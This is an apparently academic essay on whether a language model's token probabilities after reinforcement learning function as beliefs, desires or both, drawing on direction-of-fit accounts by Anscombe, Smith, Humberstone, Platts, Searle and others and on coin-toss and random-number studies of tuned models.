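# Direction of fit and the outputs of language models after reinforcement learning: belief, desire or both

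## Direction of fit and how reinforcement learning changes a language model

Direction of fit is a philosophers' term for the way a mental state or sentence relates to the world. A belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world may be fine, and the world should change to fit it. Philosophers use this distinction to separate states that represent from states that motivate, and they still argue over whether a single state could do both. Large language models are a new case for that argument. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it again to produce text that earns a reward. The model's probabilities start out as forecasts, but it is not obvious what they are after the second round of training.

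### The shopper and the detective

The usual illustration of direction of fit comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. By the end of the trip, the two lists may match word for word. If the shopper's list has "butter" on it but he bought margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the word on his list. If the detective's list has "butter" on it when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the list, and changing the word would correct it. Anscombe never used the phrase "direction of fit", but Michael Thompson, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), identifies it as the modern name for the difference she found.

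In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) says that one list of groceries could serve as either a shopping list or an inventory. Which it is depends on how people use it, and in particular on whether they correct the list or the bag when the two disagree. Similarly, we can't tell whether a probability of 0.9 is a belief or a desire just by looking at it; we have to find out what would count as its being wrong.

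Belief has the detective's direction, mind-to-world: the state should change to match the world. Desire has the shopper's direction, world-to-mind: the world should change to match the state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* puts suspecting and expecting on the side of belief, wishing and hoping on the side of desire, and draws the line by success. A belief that it will rain is true or false. A desire for rain is satisfied or unsatisfied, and a dry day does not make it false. (Philosophers disagree about whether the "should" in these definitions states a norm or merely describes how the two kinds of state tend to behave.)

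A state with both directions of fit would be a "besire". *A State of Besire* (2021) credits the word to J. E. J. Altham, who wrote about such states in a 1987 essay on moral judgement. The idea matters most to philosophers when they discuss morality. Someone who judges that she ought to keep a promise seems to hold an opinion that could be true or false, and the same judgement seems to move her to keep it. Followers of David Hume deny that one state can do both, and look for a separate desire to explain the action. Their opponents think the judgement alone might be enough to move her.

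### From predicting text to earning reward

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how a language model generates text. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability, called the token probability, to every token that might come next. The software then picks a token, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

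In the first phase of training, developers feed the model real text, often between five and fifty trillion tokens. At each position they compare the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, and adjust the model to give that token a higher probability. The result is a base model, which is trained only to predict text. It continues documents, whether or not that answers a question. Lambert gives a base model the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a document might. A later model trained to behave as an assistant also names Bush, then adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

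Reinforcement learning produces much of that second kind of behaviour. The model writes a complete response, some procedure gives the response a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would choose. In mathematics and programming, a reward model is often unnecessary because a program can check the final answer or run the code. In both cases, the model is trained on a score for the whole response and no longer has a document to match token by token, as it did in the first phase.

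Reward alone can pull a model far from ordinary text, towards whatever the scoring procedure favours. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values. A number called beta sets the strength of this penalty, and the larger it is, the closer the model stays to where it started. For an idealised version of this training, a short formula gives the new probabilities exactly in terms of the old ones and the reward. The starting point is usually a copy of the base model that developers have already trained on example answers, rather than the base model itself.

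A tuned model is a base model trained further by reinforcement learning to produce outputs that earn reward. Companies generally combine this with other kinds of training, so reinforcement learning alone may not explain every difference between a base model and the chatbot built on it.

### Calling a coin toss

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave mostly small open models fifty variants of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model gave "heads" the higher probability. When the researchers added a sentence about how often the coin lands heads, the base models' probability of "heads" changed little, staying at roughly 60 to 80 percent.

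The base model's number predicts what writers put after the prompt, and only indirectly how coins land. It is a poor forecast of coins but may be a rather good forecast of text, since people favour heads when they make up tosses. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) cites a finding that over 80 percent of the sequences people invent begin with heads. Ignoring the stated bias is harder to excuse, because a document that opens with a coin weighted towards tails presumably goes on to report more tails than most. But this too is a detective's mistake, which is corrected by changing the number.

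When asked to flip a coin in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Llama 3 produced heads 660 times out of 660 across temperature settings from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At 0 it always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. Tails appeared only at 1.5, and then very rarely. ChatGPT models gave more varied answers and refused more often.

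The two coin studies used different prompts, so they do not make a clean before-and-after comparison. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, come closer. They asked a Llama 3.1 base model and four models built on it for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. The base model's answers were fairly evenly spread, with a mild bias toward 7. The bias was far stronger in the other four, and Meta's own version answered 7 most of the time. Only one of the four training recipes included reinforcement learning in the strict sense, and a model trained just on example answers showed a milder form of the same shift. Tuning as a whole therefore strengthened an existing bias, but the study does not isolate the effect of reward.

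Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model gives "heads" a probability of 0.7 as the next word in a document about a coin toss. After tuning, the model gives it 0.99, because raters liked quick, confident calls and the early confident calls happened to be heads. One could check the 0.7 by counting how often such documents continue with "heads". If 60 percent of them do, 0.7 is too high. No similar count seems to check the 0.99. The coin does not land heads 99 times in 100, ordinary documents do not continue that way, and the second phase of training did not reward the model for matching either frequency. The probability rose because calls of "heads" scored well, so it seems to resemble the shopper's list, with "heads" as an item to get.

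The comparison is imperfect. When a response earns too little reward, training changes the model, much as the detective changes his list. The 0.99 also closely matches the model's own next word, because at temperature 1 the software uses that number to draw the word. This match cannot be the mark of desire, because it also holds for a base model whenever it generates text. Still, a token probability can be accurate because it determines how the word is drawn, whereas an ordinary weather forecast does not affect the weather.

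### What "belief" and "desire" mean here

Here, "belief" and "desire" refer to functional roles, meaning what a state does in a system. *Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* (2023) starts from the familiar view that beliefs represent the world, desires motivate an agent to change it, and the two together produce action. Philosophers ask whether corporations have beliefs and desires in this sense, and few of them suppose that a corporation feels anything. Using the words for a language model likewise implies nothing about whether it is conscious. Some theorists hold that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, while others allow attitudes that never are. The question about direction of fit can be addressed without resolving this disagreement.

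David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* offers terms for readers who would rather not grant a model beliefs at all. He defines a system as having a "quasi-belief" that something is so if one can interpret its behaviour, under a suitable scheme, as believing it (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Quasi-desire works the same way. Chalmers offers this as a stipulation, not a theory of belief, and he admits that systems can easily have such states. A Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map qualifies, since one can interpret it as believing that the apartment has a certain shape and desiring to cover it.

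Congdon objects that the term is too broad to be of much use, because it would also cover ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. The more serious limit for direction of fit is that an interpreter can credit the Roomba with a quasi-belief and a quasi-desire without learning whether they are two states or one, which is the question in dispute about a tuned model.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and desire and concludes that, on nearly all of them, language agents can have both. Language agents are systems that add memory and planning to a language model. Because the conclusion is about whole systems, it could be right even if no single token probability were a belief or a desire, just as a person can have beliefs though no single brain cell does.

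### The candidate answers

The simplest reading is that the tuned model's outputs are beliefs. The model still forecasts text, and tuning has only changed which text it forecasts, from documents in general to the replies of a well-liked assistant. Congdon leans towards this reading, arguing that the model predicts what a helpful assistant would say and that a prompt casting it as a villain immediately reverses its apparent beliefs. On this reading, the 0.99 is a forecast that such an assistant calls heads. However, it is hard to identify any such assistant, other than the tuned model itself, whose replies could prove the forecast wrong.

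Or the number might work as a desire, marking "heads" as the thing to bring about. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition, which says that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Since this definition includes beliefs, a desire to earn approval would not lead to "heads" without something like a belief that "heads" is the reply people approve of.

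This suggests a compound state, a belief and a desire that occur together but could in principle exist separately. The Roomba is probably like this, since an engineer could replace the map and leave the cleaning routine alone. A tuned model would hold a compound state if one could change its forecast of what usually follows the prompt without changing its preference for rewarded calls, and could also change the preference without changing the forecast. Many philosophers think every apparent besire is really a compound of this kind.

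A besire would not divide that way. *A State of Besire* proposes hope as a human example. If a novelist who has sold 20 copies hopes to win the Nobel Prize, his hope can be faulted as groundless, like a belief, but it can also be fulfilled, like a desire. If the 0.99 were a besire, it could be corrected both as a belief and as a desire, and there would be no separate forecast to recover from it.

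Millikan's "pushmi-pullyu representation" also has both directions of fit. Her clearest examples are animal signals, though she finds such representations in human language too, and thinks human intentions are probably an example in thought. A hen's food call has a descriptive content, roughly "there is food here now", and a directive one, roughly "come and eat". Millikan assumes, reasonably, that the call leads directly to the chick's running, without the chick forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat and drawing a conclusion. She insists that such a signal is more primitive than a belief or a desire and is not a combination of the two, so a system could use it without having either. A token probability that leads directly from prompt to output looks at least superficially similar.

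The last candidate is a disposition to act that is neither belief nor desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a number of philosophers think desire is only one of the states that can start an action. The entry cites Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who is disposed to double-fault but does not therefore want to. A chatbot's "heads" might be like the double fault, since training has made the output very likely but the output may have no purpose.

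## Conceptual analysis: what gives a state its direction of fit

Anscombe's two lists show that belief and desire differ, but they don't explain what gives a particular state its direction of fit. Philosophers have proposed several conditions. Some describe how a state tends to behave when it doesn't match the world. Others concern whether the state or the world ought to change, and one of these bases the "ought" on the intentions of whoever has the state.

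The conditions apply to attitudes "that p", where p stands for something that could be true or false, such as "it is raining". A token probability does not specify p. When a tuned model gives "heads" a probability of 0.99, p could be that the coin landed heads, that text like this usually continues with "heads", or that the model's own reply contains "heads". A forecast would naturally be about the text, and a desire about the reply, since the reply is what the model can affect. Anyone testing a model has to choose p first, or they may mistake a belief about one thing for a desire for another.

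### Smith: how a state tends to behave

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives the most widely discussed descriptive account. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person who holds it has a perception with the content that not p. A desire that p tends to survive that perception, and it disposes the person to bring p about. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will usually stop believing it on seeing an empty shelf, while someone who wants milk in the fridge will go on wanting it and may go to the shop.

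Sobel and Copp (2001) explain in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* why Smith uses the awkward phrase "a perception with the content that not p". Smith is defining belief, so he cannot use belief in the definition. Someone who perceives that the road is wet already believes that it is wet, whereas a perception with the content that the road is wet is only an appearance, which the person having it may reject.

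Illusions are a problem for Smith's condition that a belief that p tends to disappear when the believer has a perception that not-p. On a hot day, a driver often sees what look like puddles ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. An appearance removes a belief only if the person takes the appearance to be accurate, and taking it to be accurate seems to be another belief. Sobel and Copp conclude that Smith's condition either gives the wrong results or is circular. Calling the perception "evidence" does not help, because counting something as evidence against p also involves a belief.

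They also give everyday examples of people who break the condition. Fred sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it won't rain. Jim will not let any appearance shake his belief that 2 + 2 = 4. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but switches teams whenever hers starts losing. She really wants the 49ers to win, but that desire disappears when she sees them losing, much as a belief would.

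Smith suggests that some awkward desires show up in betting behaviour, since a person who wants p should be willing to buy tickets in a lottery that offers p as a prize. Sobel and Copp answer that Sue couldn't win what she wants in a lottery, because she wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, and a victory handed out as a prize would not come from one.

A better defence relies on the words "tends to". Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, compares the tendency to the solubility of sugar. Sugar stays solid in saturated water, but it is still soluble. Fred's belief might likewise have a blocked tendency to disappear. Law thinks this defence fails for visual illusions. A lecturer measures two equal lines, then adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make the lines look unequal. The lecturer still believes they are equal, and Law sees no reason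 to suppose that this belief has even a blocked tendency to disappear. Smith could reply that the measurement blocks it. But if any firm conviction can count as a blocker, it is hard to say what would show that a state lacked the tendency.

*The Motivating Power of the A Priori Obvious* (2018) restates Smith's idea in terms of rational pressure. If a man believes he has returned Mr. Snelling's money, evidence that he hasn't is a reason to drop the belief but not the goal of returning it. This handles Fred rather well, because the clouds put rational pressure on his belief even though he resists it. However, "reason" is a normative word, so the account is no longer purely descriptive. Smith may not need the simple condition. As Frost (2012) notes in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, Smith recommends in a footnote that philosophers talk about whole packages of dispositions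 instead.

The dispositions that make up a desire can overlap with those that make up a belief, though. Someone who wants a candidate to win and someone who thinks the candidate's winning would be good will say, feel and do many of the same things. If a mental state is only a pattern of such dispositions, there may be no sharp line between the two. Smith has a partial reply, since he compares a belief that p with a desire that p, and those are easy to tell apart. A sick person can want to be well without believing that she is. The overlap is between desires and beliefs about what is good, and a tuned model may present exactly this pair. If a model generally gives the replies it expects raters to like, a belief that raters would like "heads" and a desire to say "heads" will lead to much the same output.

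### Applying Smith's condition to a model

For a language model, the nearest thing to a perception is text in the prompt. Suppose a researcher adds evidence that texts of this kind continue with "tails". On Smith's account, a forecast of "heads" would weaken, while a desire for "heads" would persist and lead the model to bring "heads" about, for instance by returning to it after someone inserts "tails" into the reply. The account doesn't require anyone to set a norm, because its condition concerns only what happens, and it doesn't require the model to have intentions.

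The forum post *Direction of Fit* describes a robot whose direction of fit depends on a single parameter. The robot started with an expectation about a handshake, and the parameter controlled how much it revised that expectation on taking a person's hand. When its programmers set the parameter low, the robot kept its expectation and gave a forceful handshake, but when they set it high, the robot adapted completely and its handshake was passive and weak. The example makes Smith's idea concrete, but a language model has no known parameter of this kind, so researchers would have to infer the direction of fit from many responses.

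A state that resists evidence is a desire only if it also disposes the system to bring something about. The base models that Gupta and colleagues tested barely changed their probability of "heads" when told how a coin was weighted. These poor forecasts look more like Fred's belief about the rain than like desires, since there is no sign that they disposed the models to bring anything about.

A change in response to the prompt can be misleading too. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) treats a model as an agent that selects among predictors, each a way of continuing text, and defines the agent's "desire" as the probabilities with which it selects them. If f is a predictor and w is the text so far, then p(f | w) ∝ p(f) · p(w | f), so the chance of selecting a predictor depends on how strongly the agent favoured it beforehand and how well it accounts for the text. Reinforcement learning from human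 feedback changes p(f), the prior preference. Adding example answers to the prompt changes p(w | f), which also changes the desire. So a researcher who adds such answers and sees the probability of "heads" fall can't assume that a belief has responded to evidence.

On a dispositional view, a belief must also guide action. Stalnaker's matching definition of belief, also quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, says that to believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for this inside a model by amplifying the internal representation of a belief that the model had not acted on. The model's final decision consistently shifted in the intended direction. This suggests that something belief-like can drive a model's choices, but it doesn't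 establish whether the probability of the chosen word is itself a belief.

### Humberstone: intentions about one's own attitudes

Lloyd Humberstone, in a 1992 paper, looks for the source of the norm in the mind of the person who has the attitude. His conditions use second-order intentions, meaning intentions about one's own beliefs and desires. Frost gives them in this notation:

- Mind-to-world: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)
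- World-to-mind: Intend(p / Wp)

B stands for believing, W for wanting, ¬ for "not", and the stroke for "given that". For belief, a person intends not to believe p, given that p is false. For desire, a person intends that p be the case, given that she wants it. Humberstone thinks these intentions are part of what makes the underlying states a belief and a desire.

Humberstone's account handles some of the cases that troubled Smith. Fred may be stubborn about the weather, but he presumably intends not to believe falsehoods, so his conviction still counts as a belief. Humberstone also has a reason for choosing intention over some milder attitude. A person might enjoy believing something false, but the belief would still be mistaken, and a standard based on which beliefs we would enjoy would not explain why.

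The formula for desire does not easily fit unwelcome desires. A man who has given up smoking may want a cigarette without intending to smoke one. Humberstone concedes that "intend" is too strong for such cases but, as Frost complains, he doesn't supply a better word. Frost's more serious objection is that the account is circular, because it explains both directions of fit in terms of intention, which already has the world-to-mind direction. Humberstone acknowledges the circularity and defends his account against one version of the objection. Even if that defence works, the account can only help someone who already knows what an intention is.

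Gregory (2012) argues in *Changing direction on direction of fit* that Humberstone faces a problem similar to the standard one for Smith. Such a problem could arise because some believers may lack the intention that Humberstone describes, just as some beliefs lack the tendency that Smith describes. For example, a mother who would rather not know the truth about her son may believe he is innocent without intending to give up that belief if he is guilty.

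On Humberstone's account, the norm comes from the intentions of the state's owner. If a language model has no intentions, its states have no direction of fit, and the 0.99 probability would be neither a belief nor a desire, however closely it tracked text or reward.

One could try using the developers' intentions instead. People who train a base model intend, roughly, that it should not give a high probability to continuations that don't occur, which resembles the formula for belief. But the formula for desire would require the developers of a tuned model to intend "heads" given that the model favours "heads", and they usually don't. They intend replies that score well, and would be just as content with "tails" if raters liked it. So the developers' intentions give a base model's probability something like the direction of belief, but don't give a tuned model's probability the direction of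 desire. Using them also departs from Humberstone's account, which requires the intentions to belong to whoever has the attitude.

Alternatively, the model might have intentions of its own. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the behaviour of language models in game environments suggests the rich plans of action that belief and desire require. But a plan to win a game is about the game, while Humberstone's condition for belief requires an intention about the model's own forecasts, such as an intention not to expect "heads" when "heads" won't follow. A researcher could check whether the model revises its own estimates without being told to. This would be weak evidence of such an intention, since training might produce the habit of checking without any intention. The researcher would also have to show that the habit had the world-to-mind direction before calling it an intention,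 and that direction is what the account was meant to explain.

### Platts and Searle: what should be put right

Mark Platts's *Ways of Meaning* (1979) contains the most quoted statement of the normative view. On this view, falsity is a decisive failing in a belief, and people should discard false beliefs. If a desire is unfulfilled, that is not yet a failing in it or a reason to discard it. Instead, "the world, crudely, should be changed" to fit the desire. Platts does not fully endorse this view, partly because he suspects that all desires contain some element of belief.

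In *Intentionality* (1983), John Searle explains direction of fit in terms of responsibility. If a belief is false, the belief is at fault, and the person who holds it can correct the situation by changing it. If a desire is unfulfilled, changing the desire does not correct anything. Searle illustrates the difference with Cinderella, who takes her foot as given when she shops for shoes and looks for a shoe to fit it, while the prince takes the shoe as given and looks for a foot. Searle does not try to define direction of fit any further.

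Frost thinks Platts's word "crudely" hides a difficulty. There is no moral sense in which the world should change to suit someone's desire to commit murder out of curiosity. If the "should" is not moral, Platts needs to say what kind of "should" it is.

*Direction of Fit* (Kissine 2007) raises a different problem, about beliefs concerning the future. If someone believes that it will rain tomorrow and it stays dry, the world has failed to develop as she expected, just as it would have failed to develop as she wanted if she had wanted rain. Searle can reply that responsibility for the mismatch falls in different places in the two cases, but Kissine objects that "responsibility" is still a metaphor. The objection applies directly to token probabilities, which concern a word that hasn't appeared yet. If a model gives "heads" a probability of 0.99 and the software draws "tails", we can't tell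 from the mismatch alone whether a forecast was wrong or a desire went unfulfilled.

Sobel and Copp have two objections to normative accounts in general. Such accounts say that one should hold a belief only if it is true, while a desire may properly go unsatisfied. The first objection is that this presupposes the difference between truth and satisfaction, which the account was supposed to explain. They also argue that different norms can apply to beliefs and desires only because the two already differ in some non-normative way, just as murders are wrong because of non-moral facts about those killings. A defender might reply that norms sometimes make a thing what it is, as the rules of chess make a piece of wood a bishop. That seems a fair answer for chess. For a model, the reply would require identifying the people or procedures that made the rules.

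Here the normative view has an advantage over Humberstone's, because someone else can set the norm. Anscombe's shopper might have got his list from his wife as an order, and any mistake would still lie in what he buys. Reinforcement learning does correct the model, much as the detective corrects his list, but correcting a performer is different from correcting a record. A teacher who changes a pianist's fingering is improving how he plays, not correcting a false description of the music. To apply Platts's condition, we need to know whether developers change the 0.99 because it was inaccurate or because it led to a poor reply. This test doesn't require the model to have intentions, though we might learn more from it about the developers' aims than about the model.

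### Revision may be the wrong test

Platts and Searle tie direction of fit to what someone should revise. In *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, Archer argues that this confuses a state's direction with its aim. Someone who assumes p for the sake of argument, or fantasises that p, has no duty to stop if p is false. Yet both states represent p as being so, as a belief does. Archer proposes that a state has belief's direction if it can serve as a premise in an ordinary valid argument. From "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away", it follows that Professor Smith is away. This conclusion does not follow if we replace the first premise with the command "Shut the office door!"

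Archer's view would help with fiction. A model continuing a fantasy novel can give high probabilities to sentences that are false of the real world, and it should not be corrected for it. The test would be whether the model goes on to reason from what it has written, for example by concluding from "heads" that the person who bet on heads has won. The test applies to the sentence the model produces rather than to the probability of a single token, because that probability is not a premise.

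In *Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports*, Grano (2026) examines ordinary language, starting with Moltmann's proposal that a state has the mind-to-world direction when it is correct if and only if it is true. Calling Ann's belief "correct" means that it was true, but calling her desire "correct" doesn't mean that it came true. Grano adds a second test, based on reasons. A good reason to believe that Ann will become a doctor makes it likely that she will, but a good reason to want this need not. He finds that the two tests give different results for hope, which isn't "correct" when it comes true but can rest on good reasons to expect success. Under the second test, the direction of fit of the 0.99 depends on whether a good reason for so high a number would be that "heads" is likely to come next or that "heads" is a good thing to say.

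### Tenenbaum and Gregory: truth, goodness and reasons

Sergio Tenenbaum defines an old idea, the "guise of the good", as the view that desire always aims at the good (quoted in Archer, *The Rational Significance of Desire*, 2013). In *Direction of fit and motivational cognitivism* (2006), he suggests that the best interpretation of direction of fit concerns the ideal that guides a thinker from a first impression to a settled attitude. This ideal is truth for belief and the good for desire and intention. For example, a stick in water looks bent, but a thinker aiming at truth concludes that it is straight. A second slice of cake looks appealing, but a thinker aiming at the good may decide against it. Tenenbaum does not think this account yields a non-circular definition of belief or desire.

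Under this condition, a token probability would be a belief only if considerations of accuracy change it, and a desire only if considerations of what is worth saying change it. The thinker's own aim sets the standard, so a reward chosen by developers is not enough. The condition is hard to apply to one number produced in a single step, because it is about how a thinker moves from impressions to conclusions. It is easier to apply to a model that writes out its reasoning, weighs several considerations and then answers.

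Gregory defends a normative account that avoids some of the problems with the one Platts states "crudely". Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's condition for desire: if p is false, the state gives its owner a subjective reason to make p the case. A subjective reason is, roughly, one that counts from the person's own point of view. We can say that the would-be murderer has such a reason without approving of murder or thinking that he has most reason to commit it. The natural counterpart for belief is that if p is false, the owner has a reason to drop the state. This also covers Fred, who ought to give up his false belief about the rain whether or not he does.

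Frost objects to accounts based on reasons. If we already understand how reasons for belief differ from reasons for action, we don't need direction of fit to explain the difference, and if we don't understand it, the word "reason" won't help. Gregory could accept that direction of fit and the difference between these reasons explain each other. The objection limits what his condition can explain but does not show that the condition is false.

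 The objection limits what his condition can explain, but it does not show that the condition is false.

Gregory's condition is hard for a language model to meet. If the reply does not contain "heads", the 0.99 would have to give the model a reason, from its own point of view, to make the reply contain "heads". A low score in training is not such a reason, since it changes the model whether or not the model has, from its own point of view, a reason to change. The condition does not mention intentions, but it requires a subject for whom things can count as reasons. Researchers could at least look for a model that treats a missing "heads" as something to correct and changes its plan when the first attempt fails.

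In *Desire as Belief* (2021), Gregory goes further and argues that desires are beliefs with a certain normative content. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* gives a version on which wanting to do something is believing that one has a reason to do it. Direction of fit then describes two roles, responding to evidence and motivating action, which a single state may play towards different propositions. In a tuned model, such a state would respond to evidence about whether there is reason to say "heads" and would motivate the model to say it.

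### Whether to keep the metaphor

Some philosophers would rather drop direction of fit altogether. *In a Fitter Direction* (2008) calls the metaphor misleading because it ignores how complex the roles of belief and desire are. Frost argues in more detail that the image of two directions suggests a single relation, "ought to fit", in which mind and world swap places, and that no such relation exists.

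No familiar kind of norm works for both beliefs and desires. Moral norms fail because some desires are wicked, and norms of survival fail because a false belief can be useful. Frost thinks the best remaining candidate is a bare standard of correctness, but even that does not apply equally to beliefs and intentions. Every belief is either true or false, but Anscombe imagined a man who wants to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase that could be incorrect. Beliefs and intentions also differ in content, since one can believe almost anything, including that 2 + 2 = 4, whereas an intention is normally an intention to do something. If we stretch intentions to cover any proposition, we lose their connection with action.

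Frost instead compares a state with an event, distinguishing beliefs that are mistakes in judgement from actions that are mistakes in performance. This distinction is helpful for language models even if one keeps the direction-of-fit metaphor, which can still be useful without being perfectly symmetrical. The probability of "heads" is a state of the model, and the printed word is an event, so a researcher can ask whether the probability is inaccurate and, separately, whether the word fails to serve the reply's purpose.

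Law accepts that beliefs and desires are subject to different norms but denies that this supports Hume's followers. Their argument depends on the premise that no state can have both directions of fit, and Law offers a counterexample. Suppose someone will pay you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you come to believe it. You ought to give up the belief because you have evidence against it, but you also ought to keep it because of the money. These "oughts" are of different kinds and do not contradict each other. *Motivational cognitivism and the argument from direction of fit* (2006) reaches a similar result for moral beliefs, which it classes with desires for their role in practical reasoning and with beliefs for what would satisfy them.

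The pixie case shows less than Law needs. The money gives you a reason to keep the belief, but it does not make you want pixies on the wall or move you to put them there. Similarly, the 0.99 could be an inaccurate forecast and an effective way to earn reward without being a desire for "heads". Law does show that a conflict between the two standards would not rule out a single state being subject to both.

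The table sets out the main conditions and what a researcher could look for under each.

| Account | Condition for mind-to-world | Condition for world-to-mind | What researchers could observe in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | The state tends to disappear when it appears that not p | The state tends to endure and disposes its owner to bring p about | Whether contrary evidence in the prompt lowers the probability, and whether the model works its way back to a word after someone replaces it |
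| Humberstone | Given that p is false, the owner intends not to believe p | Given that the owner wants p, the owner intends that p be the case | Whether the model revises its own estimates without instructions to do so, which would be weak evidence of an intention |
| Platts and Searle | A mismatch is the state's fault, and the state should change | A mismatch is not the state's fault, and the world should change | Whether developers and users treat the number as inaccurate or the reply as a poor performance |
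| Tenenbaum | Truth guides the step from first impression to settled attitude | The good guides that step | Whether considerations of accuracy or of value change the answer when the model reasons in writing |
| Gregory | If p is false, the owner has a reason to drop the state (the natural counterpart of his condition for desire) | If p is false, the state gives its owner a subjective reason to make p the case | Whether the model treats a missing outcome as something to put right and changes its plan after a failure |

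## Conceptual arguments over whether one state can have both directions

Each of these accounts gives one condition for belief and another for desire, but leaves open whether one state could meet both. Philosophers came to this question by thinking about moral judgements.

### Why philosophers proposed besires

Suppose Maria judges that she ought to visit her father in hospital. Her judgement could be wrong, perhaps because he has already gone home, but it also seems to motivate her. If she said she ought to go but had no inclination to, her friends might wonder whether she meant it.

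Edwards (2011), in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*, sets out the difficulty as four claims, which he takes from the philosopher David Brink:

1. Moral judgements express beliefs.
2. Moral judgements entail motivation.
3. Motivation involves a desire or some other favourable attitude.
4. No belief is necessarily connected with a desire or other favourable attitude.

These claims can't all be true. If Maria's judgement is a belief, and it always motivates her, and motivation always involves a desire, then at least one belief is necessarily connected to a desire.

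Hume's followers keep the last two claims. Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, gives a precise version of them, on which nobody acts without a desire, and action requires no mental states besides that desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He adds that reasoning can change a person's desires only if one of its premises is a desire. Humeans accept that beliefs often lead straight to action. As Law points out, anyone who learns that the building is on fire will immediately be motivated to leave. Humeans say that the person already had a desire, such as a desire not to be burned, and that the belief would not have motivated her without it.

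A besire, Altham's word for a single state that is both judgement and motivation, would remove the conflict. Maria would not need a separate desire, because her judgement would already motivate her. Edwards calls such a state "unitary", meaning that it is, in some sense, indivisible.

One can explain how moral judgements motivate without accepting besires. Bromwich argues that every belief can motivate without a conceptually independent desire, so moral beliefs are not special in this respect. A summary on the philosophy index PhilPapers describes a view on which Maria's belief directly produces a new desire to visit her father, without help from any earlier desire. Another possibility is that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together. *Desire Beyond Belief* describes one such position, on which believing something to be good requires a corresponding desire for it. Smith,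 the best-known critic of besires, also holds a view of this kind. According to Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith thinks that judging an action good means judging that one would desire it if fully rational, and that rational people will desire what they judge they would desire. On all these views except Bromwich's, the belief and the desire remain two states.

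### Smith's argument from inconsistency

Smith's first argument against besires relies on his own account of direction of fit. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, and later in *The Moral Problem*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A besire that p would have the directions of both a belief that p and a desire that p.
2. Because it had the direction of belief, it would tend to disappear when it appeared that not p.
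3. Because it had the direction of desire, it would tend to persist in exactly the same situation.
4. No state can tend to do both, so there are no besires.

The standard reply is that the two directions can concern different contents. Holton's example is the judgement that racism is wrong. Someone who makes this judgement wants there to be less racism, not for racism to be wrong. An argument that racism is permissible would threaten her judgement, but news of a racist attack would not. So the state does not have to both vanish and persist in the same situation. Law notes that Margaret Little makes a similar reply. Ross and Turner (2005) also make one in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency*.

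This reply seems to succeed, because nobody who proposed besires needed the belief and the desire to have the same content. It would also work for a tuned model, whose state might both represent that raters like "heads" and direct the model to write "heads". Evidence that raters now prefer "tails" should weaken such a state, but the appearance of "tails" in a half-finished reply should not.

Edwards's reply is less convincing. He compares a besire to an American football team, which tends both to score points and to stop points from being scored. But the team tends to score its own points and prevent its opponents', so these tendencies don't conflict. The team also has separate players for attack and defence, which makes it look more like a compound state than a besire. Edwards tries to avoid this problem by considering only the attacking players, who prevent the other side from scoring whenever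 they keep the ball. Even so, his example only shows that one thing can have two compatible tendencies, which Smith never denied.

### Smith's argument from separability

Smith's second argument applies even if the two directions of fit attach to different contents. Suppose Maria becomes depressed. She still judges that she ought to visit her father, but she has no desire to go. If the judgement and the desire were one state, she could not lose one and keep the other. Smith concludes from such cases that apparent besires are really beliefs accompanied by desires.

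*Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* distinguishes the Humean claim that beliefs and desires are modally separable, meaning that it is always possible to have one without the other, from the Humean claim that they are causally separable, meaning that either can cause the other. Maria's depression is evidence for modal separability.

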